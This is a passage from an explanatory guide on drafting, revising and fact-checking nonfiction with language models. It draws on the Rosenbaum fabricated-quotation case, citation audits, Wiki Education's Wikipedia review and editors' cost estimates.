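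People looked for convenient evidence before chatbots, but someone searching by hand has to go past the titles of the other 32 studies and may stop to read one. A model that returns only what the writer asked for removes that chance. It may also accept a false premise, as models sometimes did in the logic puzzles that Yang and colleagues used.

Asking a model for a quotation to support an argument makes the problem worse, because the model may restate the writer's argument in the voice of a respected expert. The invented quotation fits the chapter so well that the writer is tempted to keep it and an editor has little reason to question it.

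A writer can ask the model what researchers have found about children's reading, without mentioning phones or the expected answer, and then ask separately for the strongest evidence against the chapter's claim. Neither request guarantees a balanced list of studies. A recent systematic review is a useful comparison, since it should include studies that don't fit the claim.

### The case of *The Future of Truth*

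An imprint of BenBella Books published Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* on May 12, 2026, with a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. A week later The New York Times reported, in *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, that the sections it had reviewed contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations.

| Attributed to | What was wrong | What could have exposed it |
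|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | Swisher never said it | Looking for the original article, or asking Swisher |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | Two passages are not in the book cited, and Barrett says they are wrong | Searching the book |
| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | The words are genuine but come from a 2023 radio interview, not the book cited | Searching the book, then finding the interview |
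| Lee McIntyre, research fellow at Boston University | The first part is accurate, but McIntyre did not say the second part verbatim | Comparing the whole quotation with the original |

McIntyre told the newspaper that the ideas in the flagged quotations agreed with his work. Even an editor who knew that work well might have noticed nothing wrong. The case of Barrett, a psychologist, was more serious because the invented passages attributed views to her that she rejects.

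Rosenbaum began the book in 2022 and at first did the research without AI. According to New York Magazine's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren't Remotely Ready for AI*, AI became a "research partner" as the writing went on. Rosenbaum asked it for quotes on a subject and found them occasionally spectacular, often serviceable and sometimes "staggeringly wrong". He meant to double-check everything. He also used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, and disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgments. He has always maintained that AI didn't write the book.

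Rosenbaum had seen ChatGPT invent quotations from transcripts and described this in the interview with Lasica that appeared on the day of publication, so a lack of warning can't explain the errors.

In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), Rosenbaum says the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. By October he put the number of quotations that did not hold up at 26. He says the early hallucinations were easy to spot because they had dead links, false DOIs or quotes without a source. The editors and proofreaders caught errors of that kind but missed some that read cleanly.

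Editors who look for things that seem wrong can be expected to miss most plausible errors. Suppose a manuscript contains 80 clumsy errors and 20 plausible ones, and the editors catch 95% of the clumsy errors and 10% of the plausible ones. They remove 78 errors and probably feel they have been thorough. But 18 of the 22 remaining errors are plausible, and another round of the same editing will find few of them.

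Rosenbaum adds that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, a quotation that the writer copied correctly could later become wrong, and only comparing the final text with the source would reveal the change. This could explain a quotation like McIntyre's, which is partly genuine. It explains Barrett's two passages less well, since they aren't in the cited book and she says they are wrong. Those more likely came from asking a model for quotations.

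The reported number of errors changed as people kept looking. Rosenbaum first acknowledged "a handful". Countercraft's *The Ghostwriter in the Machine, LLM Author Psychosis, and Other Saturday Sundries* reports that he then told an interviewer there were five, one of them a citation error, and guessed that this was below average for nonfiction. The notes to a podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), gave a figure of about 20 AI-fabricated quotes, after the October count of 26. The last two figures may be compatible, since 26 could include genuine quotations with the wrong source, like Broussard's.

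The literary newsletter Countercraft doubts that most nonfiction books contain more than four hallucinated quotations, and points out that the fake quotes were only the easiest errors to catch. In his defence, Rosenbaum had told *Wired* that 82% of journalists use AI every day, but Countercraft found that the figure came from a survey in which 82% had used some form of AI at least once in the past year. Countercraft also rejects the claim that AI wrote none of the book, because a model that composes a published quotation has written part of the book.

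Miller's Book Review's *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing* makes a simpler objection, that a conscientious author goes back through the endnotes and checks the quotations. The revised edition has more than 400 citations. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 33 hours, which is tedious but short compared with the four years the book took. The critics are right about this, and Rosenbaum accepts responsibility for the errors. The publisher's editing was no substitute for the author's own checking, because publishers generally have no contractual duty to check facts (see "Checking an AI-assisted text before publication").

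Because of the errors that reached print, hosts canceled events and dropped a podcast they had already recorded. Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction and published a revised edition, for which he confirmed the new Swisher quotation with her. The advice in Harbinger's notes is to treat a citation as the start of a fact check, open every link and confirm that the exact words are on the page.

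### How often invented references reach print

One notorious book is weak evidence of how common such errors are. Scientific papers provide better figures because software can compare their standard reference lists with databases.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Among the 97.1 million references they could verify, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. That is about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 890. The rate rose steeply, from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr (2026) in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*.

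Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in another 2.5 million papers, from three preprint servers and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. They searched large databases for the title of each reference and measured how much the share of titles they could not find had risen since before ChatGPT. These were the estimated shares of hallucinated references by August 2025:

| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share | In a book with 400 references |
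|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 0.8 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine | 0.27% | 1.1 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 1.6 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 7.6 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

The two audits give very different rates of fabricated references in medicine. Even at the rate Topaz and colleagues found in early 2026, about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, only about one in 7,000 of the references checked was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 370 for PubMed Central.

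Much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have neither. Zhao and colleagues could count those too, but they attributed the whole rise in untraceable titles to hallucination, so their figure would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more obscure material after 2022. They consider their figure a lower bound, because they counted only references whose titles don't exist. The true rate may lie between the two, but both audits found a sharp increase from mid-2024.

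Most affected papers contain few invented references. Topaz and colleagues' audit found an average of 1.4 per affected paper, although one paper had 18 among its 30 references. Zhao and colleagues found that the growth came mainly from papers in which no more than a tenth of references were untraceable. This pattern suggests authors accepting a few suggested references without opening them, rather than a small group producing entirely fake papers.

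Editors and reviewers miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Experts in language models also miss them in their own papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three major conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025.

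Publishers also do little after publication. At the time of the audit, they had taken no action, such as a correction or retraction, on 98.4% of the affected biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception, a journal editor who wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson because a hallucinated citation had involved her work.

The evidence for other kinds of writing consists only of individual cases. Zhao and colleagues cite fake references in a US government report on children's health and a court filing in which a leading law firm blamed AI hallucinations for errors. Deloitte's report for the Australian government and Vandermeersch's newsletter are further examples. The newsletter provides a rate, 15 of 53 posts, but for only one writer. None of these cases shows how many filings, articles or consultancy reports contain invented material, because nobody started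 from a representative sample. Zhao and colleagues make the reasonable guess that the problem is worse outside science, where there are fewer databases to check against, but they didn't measure it.

A more common fault may be citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. Baethge and Jergas found a 16.9% error rate for medical citations, far above any rate in the table. Zhao and colleagues also consider such citations more common than invented titles and harder to detect. A writer who has confirmed only that all 400 references exist has not checked for this fault.

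### Bad references and accusations of AI use

Software that looks for invented references can catch most of them, but it also flags many real ones. Badalova and Mayr, who work at a German social science institute, tested five such programs on 104 references they had checked by hand. They had found problems in 33, from a wrong DOI to a work they couldn't verify, and the other 71 were sound.

| Program | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
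|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, so it is useful to an author willing to look up everything it flags. But if it flagged sound references at the same rate in a book with 400 references, one of them invented, the author would have to check about 200 false alarms. The test used only three documents, and the programs often failed because they misread the PDF or a database lacked the work. A clean reference list in a standard format might produce fewer false alarms.

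Mistakes of this kind can distort research on the subject. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17% of references in a set of survey papers about language models were phantoms. The figure was too high because of how the software extracted and classified the citations. A second check, using the source files of 50 papers, put the rate of fabricated references at about 0.14%.

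Even a reference that doesn't exist may not have come from AI. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers, as other possible causes. Authors also made many mistakes in references before language models existed, so Zhao and colleagues measured the rise above an earlier baseline instead of labeling individual references as hallucinated.

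A misconduct complaint against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and attributed the faults to "ordinary editing mistakes". Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). The dismissal doesn't mean that the references were correct. A reader who finds a faulty reference can show that it is wrong and ask for a correction without claiming to know what caused the error.

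Publishers can also withdraw a book over a false quotation, whether or not a model wrote the quotation. In August 2026 New York University Press withdrew all copies of C. W. Howell's *Designer Science*, a history of intelligent design, because Howell had falsely quoted another scholar, according to Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* (2026).

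## Having a model draft or revise factual prose

Once the research is done, a model can draft the text from memory or a web search, draft it from supplied sources, or revise the writer's own draft. The choice affects where claims the writer has never seen can enter the text, and therefore what the writer has to check.

| Way of working | Where a new claim can enter | What the writer has to check |
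|---|---|---|
| The model drafts from memory or a web search | Any sentence | Every claim, against a source the writer may first have to find |
| The model drafts from supplied sources | Wherever it adds to the sources, misreads them or connects two facts | Every claim, against the supplied pages |
| The model revises the writer's text | Any passage it changes | Every change, against the previous version |

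### Starting from the source or from the sentence

A writer who works from sources reads the source before writing the sentence. If a county survey records that a flood destroyed 14 houses, the writer can take a few seconds to put the figure into a sentence and note the page number while the page is still open. Anyone who checks the sentence later can then go straight to that page.

Someone checking a model's finished draft has to trace every sentence back to a source, which a writer who started from the source would already know. Even if the draft cites a source, that source may not support the claim. A figure missing from the cited source may still be correct and come from somewhere else, so the checker has to search further or cut it.

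### 178 articles on Wikipedia

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes what this work involved for an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, mostly in university courses, and brings in about 19% of the new active editors on the English Wikipedia. In early 2025 its staff saw more and more text with typical signs of chatbot use, such as bold words in odd places. That didn't matter much if the text was accurate, so they set out to check whether it was.

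Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, used Pangram, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text, to check all 3,078 new articles from the programs since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. About half of the staff then spent a month reviewing the text of those articles.

They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about 12, had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because the sources were real but didn't contain the cited claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Checking only whether the sources existed would have caught about a dozen bad articles and missed more than a hundred others.

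The staff spent far longer cleaning up than the new editors had probably spent writing. They moved recent articles back to draft pages, cut others down to a few lines and proposed the worst for deletion. Wiki Education concludes that its staff would need far more time to verify AI-generated articles than to research and write the articles from scratch. This is a judgement by people who had just done the checking, not a timed comparison.

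The review has several limits. Beginners wrote the articles, and they may not have known how to instruct a chatbot or what to look for in its output. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably cite more accurately. The review also covered only articles that Pangram flagged. Pangram would have been less likely to flag a chatbot's draft that a participant had rewritten sentence by sentence with the sources open, so the 178 articles probably overrepresent text that people pasted in unchanged.

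The staff also didn't check a similar set of unflagged articles in the same way, so the review has no human baseline. This weakens the two-thirds figure, since a single bad citation may have been enough for an article to fail. At the 16.9% error rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers, an article with ten citations would have an 84% chance of containing at least one faulty one. The stronger evidence against the chatbots is that in most of the articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. The highest error rate that Baethge and Jergas would expect from a study of human authors is 46%.

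In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education told participants never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia and automatically emailed anyone whose text the detector Pangram flagged as AI-generated. It had expected about 25% of participants to add AI-generated text to live articles, based on the earlier trend. Pangram flagged live text from only 5% of the 6,357 new editors.

The follow-up in July, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the share of student work flagged by Pangram had fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. Most of the flagged work was in drafts and exercises. Some of the fall may be due to better-disguised AI text, since tools that make such text look human are improving and Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much Pangram misses.

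Staff now remove flagged text from live articles and ask the person who added it to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarises. Anyone who can do this may put the text back. This means the contributor, rather than the staff, has to trace the claims back to their sources. The procedure also works whether or not Pangram was right, since someone who wrote the text from sources should be able to find the paragraphs quickly.

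### Wikipedia's rule

Volunteer editors adopted a stricter rule on AI-generated text across English Wikipedia on March 20, 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The site had previously prohibited only using AI to generate whole new articles, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stricter rules against AI-generated content*. The new rule also covers text in existing articles. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and they overwhelmingly supported the rule.

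The rule has two exceptions, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may use a model to translate articles from other languages. They may also ask it to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some after review, provided the model adds no content of its own. According to the rule, a model can go further than the editor asked and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Wiki Education discourages its participants from using either exception.

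Wikipedia's rule on writing articles with large language models is a content guideline, though people often call it a ban. Editors should generally follow it, but it allows exceptions. One veteran editor told Adair that it wasn't strict enough.

The rule makes particular sense for Wikipedia because the person who saves time there is rarely the one who checks the text. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed it, pointed out that an AI agent can add text 24 hours a day, and volunteers then have to deal with the result. An author who checks every sentence of a generated draft doesn't leave that work to anyone else.

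### Book manuscripts that a model drafted

Josh Bernoff, who edits and ghostwrites books, writes in *10 painful truths about your AI-assisted book manuscript* (2026) that about 90% of the projects he now works on are at least partly AI-assisted. His clients mostly seem to think that AI is saving them time.

Generated manuscripts often make the same argument in similar ways in several chapters. People repeat themselves too, but Bernoff explains in *The AI surcharge* that the repetition in generated text is scattered, so an editor on page 206 may not remember reading nearly the same thing on page 6. A likely cause is that authors generate each chapter without giving the model the earlier ones.

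A more expensive fault is that the text often doesn't say what the author thinks. An editor normally works out what a writer was trying to say and helps them say it better, but the author may not have had anything in mind for a generated passage. Bernoff has quoted prices for rewording AI text and found the work much harder than that, because the editor first has to interview the author to learn what the book should say.

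The writer Freddie deBoer reports in *LLMs Were Mostly (But Not Entirely) Useless at Extra-Textual Tasks* that he had to explain so much to get a model to make exactly the argument he wanted that he saved no time. When he gave only a short instruction, the model produced an argument he would never want to put his name to, and correcting it was just as laborious.

A randomised trial gives these complaints some support. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. People who had the model generate much of their text were 69% more likely than the control group, who had no model, to produce an essay that took neither side. They also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied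 with them as the control group was with theirs. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group.

The trial can't show that heavy use caused all of the difference, because it randomly assigned access to the model but let participants choose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write.

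### What the extra editing costs

Bernoff charges 50% more for editing AI-generated text and wants other editors to do the same. In *How editors should handle AI-generated manuscripts*, he estimates from experience that such text takes at least 50% more work than the same number of well-written human words, although it is less likely to have major structural problems. He says the surcharge is also meant to discourage clients from having AI write for them, so it is only a loose measure of the extra work.

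Bernoff's *Inside an AI editing contract* reproduces a contract in which the client pays a total of $53,000. Of that, $36,000 is for rewriting an AI-drafted book, which is twice the usual price of a developmental edit. Bernoff has to replace every word, partly because AI-generated text isn't eligible for copyright in the United States. The price doesn't include fact-checking, and the client remains responsible for errors of fact in the draft, including misquotations.

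Authors whose time is valuable enough might still gain despite the extra $18,000. To cover it, an author would have to save 180 hours of writing if their time is worth $100 an hour, but only 36 if it is worth $500. A ghostwriter who commented on the contract had worked on four books that first-time authors had drafted with models. The ghostwriter thought drafting this way was a good use of the authors' time, which was worth more than the ghostwriter's own.

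Whether an AI draft saves money also depends on what the author would have done otherwise. Bernoff would have charged much more to ghostwrite the book, and he took the editing job only after reading the whole manuscript and finding it well organised. An author who was going to hire a ghostwriter can therefore save money by starting with a good AI draft. An author who was going to write the book anyway pays for an edit that costs twice as much, and still has to check the facts.

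### Drafting from the writer's own notes

The most encouraging reports come from people who supply the facts themselves. In January 2026 the Cleveland newspaper *The Plain Dealer* and its website, Cleveland.com, started an "AI rewrite desk". Reporters send in their notes, an in-house version of ChatGPT turns them into a story, and an editor, Joshua Newman, checks it. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the reporters produce as many stories a week as before but have an extra day for reporting. One of them used the time to listen to farmers in rural Lorain County who were worried about a land deal.

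In the arrangement Business Report (2026) describes, the reporter gets each story back for a final review before publication. This is probably the most important step, because the reporter was at the meeting or did the interview and can see at once if the draft attributes a remark to the wrong councillor. Trattner (2026) makes the same point in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, writing that "the check is cheap for whoever did the work" about newsrooms that use AI on more than 200 stories a day and still have a person check every one.

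The drafts do contain errors, most often in quotations. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that none had reached publication, but she said this after only about six weeks, and her claim covers only errors that someone had noticed. The stories are also mostly short and simple. Newman's time has to be counted against the extra day, because the company hired Newman to run the desk. If that job is full-time, five reporters would each have to gain a day a week to offset it, or fewer if Newman also does editing that the stories would have needed anyway.

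Some columnists and independent reporters work in a similar way. Jim VandeHei of the news company Axios talks through ideas by voice with Claude, which keeps notes, picks out the best phrases and challenges assumptions. They then produce a draft column. In *Writing with AI*, VandeHei (2026) says the output is often excellent but too wordy. According to Wired's *Meet the Tech Reporters Using AI*, the technology reporter Alex Heath dictates ideas to Claude and lets it write the first draft. Claude can also read his email, notes and interview transcripts.

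Transformer's *How I use AI as a journalist* describes giving Claude an outline in bullet points, asking for a finished article and then rewriting almost all of it. Having a draft to look at makes the writing easier to start. Few of the model's claims can end up in the final article, because hardly any of its sentences do.

None of these people timed their work with and without the model, and writers for whom it failed have less reason to describe their methods. But the reports agree that the writer needs to already have the material and be able to recognise a claim that isn't in it, which was probably not the case for the flagged Wikipedia articles.

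### What can go wrong with supplied sources

Supplying a model with the facts reduces the ways it can introduce errors but doesn't eliminate them. Bernoff warns authors to check every quotation a model provides, even one from an interview they conducted themselves. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that when The Daily Beast, a news site, tried having AI write 150-word summaries of news stories, an error got through despite safeguards. One error doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that even a very short text written from a supplied source needs checking.

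The words that connect two facts are easy to overlook. Suppose a reporter's notes record that a council approved a warehouse on Monday and that the mayor's chief of staff resigned on Tuesday. A draft that says the chief of staff resigned "after the vote" is accurate, but one that says "over the vote" adds a possibly defamatory claim that isn't in the notes, even though both facts are. A checker who verifies only names, dates and numbers will miss it.

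Checking a draft against a supplied source also requires understanding the source. *When Students Write with AI* (Yang and Lin, 2026) describes an undergraduate who gave a model several research papers on a type of power converter and asked for a figure comparing three ways of controlling it. In all three, the important quantity is the delay between two voltage waves, but the figure showed it as the length of time a single wave stays on. The figure looked professional, and the student put it in the thesis. Yang and Lin chose their examples because students had missed the errors, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

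A writer can keep each claim linked to its source by numbering the notes and telling the model to cite the note it used by number after each sentence. The numbers may be wrong, so the writer still has to look at each note, but doesn't have to search for it. A sentence without a number is a good place to start checking.

### When a copyedit changes the facts

Revision seems safer than drafting because the claims are already in the text. The risk is that a model asked only to improve the language may change what the text says. These invented examples show how small the change can be:

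| Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "They never give us nothing for Sundays," Hale said. | "They never gave us anything for Sundays," Hale said. | The speaker's words |
| The mill employed almost 600 people. | The mill employed over 600 people. | The number |
| Draining the marsh probably made the floods worse. | Draining the marsh made the floods worse. | How certain the claim is |
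| The company says it warned the tenants. | The company warned the tenants. | Who vouches for the claim |

Every sentence on the right reads well, so someone who has only the revised text has no reason to suspect any of them. This may be how errors got into some of the quotations in Rosenbaum's book.

Abdulhai and colleagues found changes of this kind when they had three small commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models were given various instructions, including one to fix only the grammar. One student had argued that the perks of the cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning of the essays least overall, reversed the comparison in its grammar edit, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition,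 that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The argument no longer made sense, because the new sentence gave a reason for adopting the cars as a reason to wait.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured such changes across all the essays using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and cut 31–56% of the pronouns.

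These results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026, which should follow a narrow instruction better. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, and advice to strengthen an argument conflicts with an instruction to correct only the grammar. But the feedback can't fully explain the results, because the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more without it.

### Comparing the two versions

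Word processors can compare two versions of a document and mark every word that differs. In the examples above, the comparison would mark "almost" and "over", and the writer would see at once that the number had changed. A writer who had already checked the original could put "almost" back without opening the source again.

The time saved depends on how much the model changes. Suppose a writer has checked a chapter with 150 claims, and a light copyedit rewords 20 of them. At 30 seconds each, comparing those 20 with the earlier version takes ten minutes. If the model rewrites the whole chapter, the comparison marks almost everything as changed, and the writer has to go through all 150 claims again. Comparing versions also doesn't reveal errors that were already in the original.

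A safer method is to ask the model for a list of suggested changes and make the good ones by hand, so that nothing else in the text can change. Wikipedia's exception for copyediting works in much the same way, with the editor deciding which of the model's suggestions to accept. Yang and Lin recommend a classroom exercise in which students write a draft, have AI revise it, and then compare the two to find places where the revision is less clear or less accurate.

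Repeated revision adds to the risk. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and subtitles. They gave each model an editing task and then its reverse, such as splitting a charity's ledger into files by type of expense and then merging them. A perfect model would restore the original document, so any difference was damage.

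The three best models preserved 94–97% of the content after two edits and 72–81% after 20. The errors were few but severe, and the models gave no sign of them. A model's score after two edits did not reliably predict its score after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after two edits, but after 20 GPT-5 preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 preserved 64%.

Those models are no longer the strongest, and the test was deliberately harsh. Nobody looked at the document between edits, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* points out that many commercial products add checks that the test lacked. Splitting and merging a ledger is also harder than polishing a paragraph. Errors can accumulate in a chapter in the same way, but not necessarily at the rates the test found. A writer who asks for five rounds of polishing should compare the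 result with the last version whose facts someone checked, because comparing the fifth round with the fourth won't reveal a number that changed only in the second.

### Using a model without taking its text

Wiki Education still recommends AI for research and for feedback on drafts people have written themselves. In late 2025 it asked students in seven classes to fill in an anonymous survey each time they used AI for their Wikipedia work. Students rated the tool helpful in 87% of the 102 responses, according to Wiki Education. They used it to spot missing sections in an article, find sources and the databases that held them, compare a draft with the assignment's requirements, and correct spelling.

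No student reported using generative AI to draft text, though they knew they weren't supposed to. One asked for a more casual version of a finished draft but discarded the result because it didn't capture the intended meaning. The survey was informal and measured only whether students felt helped. Still, the uses they listed plausibly did help, because a bad suggestion wastes a little time but doesn't change the article unless the student acts on it.

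deBoer tried a similar division of labour while writing a novel that he started in 2025. He wrote every word and gave ChatGPT and Claude only the chores around the manuscript, most of which a nonfiction author has too. Both wrote adequate one-sentence summaries of the chapters, with nothing invented. The summaries saved little time, because he always needed slightly more detail than they gave and went back to the chapters.

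The models did best at checking for contradictions. They flagged events that were out of order and things a character remembered wrongly, with few false alarms. But they missed some real problems, so he would still want several people to read the book. They failed at judging how prominent each character was, and Claude ranked the protagonist in the bottom half.

deBoer describes himself as a sceptic, and one novel is a small test. One of the errors he found would matter in any long manuscript. He asked Claude to compare Chapter Five with a later chapter when he meant Chapter Six. Claude found the right passage in Chapter Six, quoted it correctly and called it Chapter Five. If he had looked for the problem in Chapter Five, he would have found nothing and might have decided that it didn't exist. An author can reduce this risk by describing the scene or fact and asking the model where it appears,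 instead of supplying a chapter number that may be wrong.

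## Checking an AI-assisted text before publication

Someone has to check a chapter before it goes to print, whether a model drafted it, revised it or only supplied some of its facts. Magazines worked out how to do this long before language models existed. According to an online textbook from NC State, a magazine's checker goes through every statement in a story, while a newspaper editor only spot-checks the facts. Borel writes in *Fact-checking 101* that the checker should also be independent of the writer, the editor and the producer.

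AI-assisted text needs the magazine method of checking every fact. An editor doing spot checks tends to pick out what looks odd, but may miss a model's errors, which usually look like the rest of the text. Most authors have no checking department, so they have to check the facts themselves or pay someone to do it.

### The steps of a fact-check

1. Wait until the writer and editor agree on the text, then read it through once for its argument without checking anything.
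2. Mark every checkable claim, including those in headings, captions, tables and maps.
3. Write the source beside each claim, with a page number or the time in a recording. If the only source is a model's answer, write "none".
4. Contact the people who appear in the text early, because they usually take longest to reach.
5. Open each source, find the passage and read enough around it to know what it means. Only then tick off the claim.
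6. Compare every quotation with the recording or page, word for word.
7. Ask people to confirm what no document can settle.
8. Correct the errors and check the corrections.
9. After the last edit, compare the final version with the checked one and recheck whatever changed.

One sentence may need several marks because it makes several claims. For example, "The flood of 1911 destroyed 14 houses, the town's worst loss, because the mill had drained the marsh" contains a year, a number, a comparison with every other flood and a cause. A county survey may be enough to confirm the year and the number, but the checker needs a list of floods for the comparison and a hydrologist for the cause. If the writer puts a single mark at the end of the sentence, a hurried checker will find the 14 houses in the survey and tick off all four claims.

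Step 3 changes most when a model has written the text. The Science Writer's *Fact-Based Reporting and Annotating Guide* tells authors to annotate every fact, including quotations and scenes they saw themselves. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), a reporter typically gives the checker sources and notes along with the draft. A writer who has worked from a model's draft may have no sources or notes to give. Asking the model afterwards to find a source for each sentence is risky because it means looking for support for claims that nobody has checked.

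Writers are tempted to skip step 6 when a quotation reads well. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whom Rosenbaum misquoted, told Northeastern Global News that he had published a chatbot's quotations "without checking them against the primary source, my book" (*Book publishing's AI panic is here*).

CJR's *The perils of publishing without a fact-checking net* (2019) gives an example of step 7. The reporter Sarah Carr went over scenes in her book about New Orleans schools with the people who had been there, and sent them long emails paraphrasing what she had written about them. The article also describes a related practice of the science journalist Charles Mann, who sent parts of a book to about 25 experts. A plant biologist noticed that Mann had written "ovary" instead of "ovule", an error that a checker without the biologist's training could easily have missed.

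Mann also warns that checkers can't fix a text in which "every sentence is right but the whole thing is wrong". Borel's definition of fact-checking therefore includes asking whether the individual facts add up to a reasonable account. An AI-assisted text is worth rereading in full after step 8 with that question in mind, since a correction may have removed the only evidence for a later conclusion.

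### Which claims to check first

If time may run out, the order matters. A sensible rule is to start where a minute of checking prevents the most expected harm:

chance that the claim is wrong × later cost of the error ÷ time to check it.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Claim | Chance of error | Later cost | Time to check | Minutes saved per minute of checking |
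|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation that a model supplied from memory | 20% | 600 minutes | 5 minutes | 24 |
| Accusation against a named person | 2% | 6,000 minutes | 20 minutes | 6 |
| Figure taken from a supplied report | 2% | 120 minutes | 1 minute | 2.4 |
| Year of a famous event | 0.25% | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.15 |

The accusation ranks below the quotation only because it takes longer to check. Writers should still not publish it unchecked, because the possible harm to the person accused is hard to express in minutes.

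Published corrections give some idea of where people make mistakes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*. Wrong names of people, companies, places and the like accounted for 57, and another 23 involved a wrong Japanese character with the right sound, most often in a person's name. Numbers, dates and units accounted for 79. Together these make up about two-thirds of the corrections, though they may be over-represented, because people notice when a newspaper gets their name wrong, while a misleading summary is less likely to lead to a printed correction.

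Models make different mistakes. Iwamoto and colleagues also examined 620 wrong answers from two collections of hallucinations, and only one contained a wrong character, a wrong unit or a number with too many or too few digits. When a model got a number wrong, the false number usually had as many digits as the true one. An editor who asks whether a figure is roughly the right size will catch a reporter who typed two tons for 20,000. The same question will rarely catch a model that wrote 640 for 460, so the checker has to look up the figure.

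### What a full check costs

Checking time depends mainly on whether the checker has the sources. Suppose a claim takes four minutes to check when the checker has to find the source, and one minute when the writer has kept the document and noted the page. The 150-claim chapter then takes 10 hours to check without the writer's sources and 2.5 hours with them. If a model saves five hours of drafting but leaves the writer without sources, the extra 7.5 hours of checking exceed the time saved.

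Both of those times are assumptions, but survey data suggest they are realistic. *Editorial Rates*, based on a survey of Editorial Freelancers Association members about their work in 2023, lists the usual price of fact-checking as $55 to $72.50 an hour and the usual speed as two to four 250-word pages an hour. At those rates, checking the 3,000-word chapter takes three to six hours, or 1.2 to 2.4 minutes per claim, and costs $165 to $435.

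Checking an 80,000-word book would take 80 to 160 hours and cost about $4,400 to $11,600. This is consistent with the $7,000 to $10,000 that New York Magazine gives as a typical range for an outside checker, with longer books costing more. The price can be much lower if the writer has recorded the source of each claim. A book of twenty chapters like the example takes 200 hours to check at four minutes a claim, but only 50 at one minute. At the association's rates, the 150 hours saved would cost $8,250 to $10,875. If noting a source takes 15 seconds, the writer would spend 12.5 hours doing so for all 3,000 claims.

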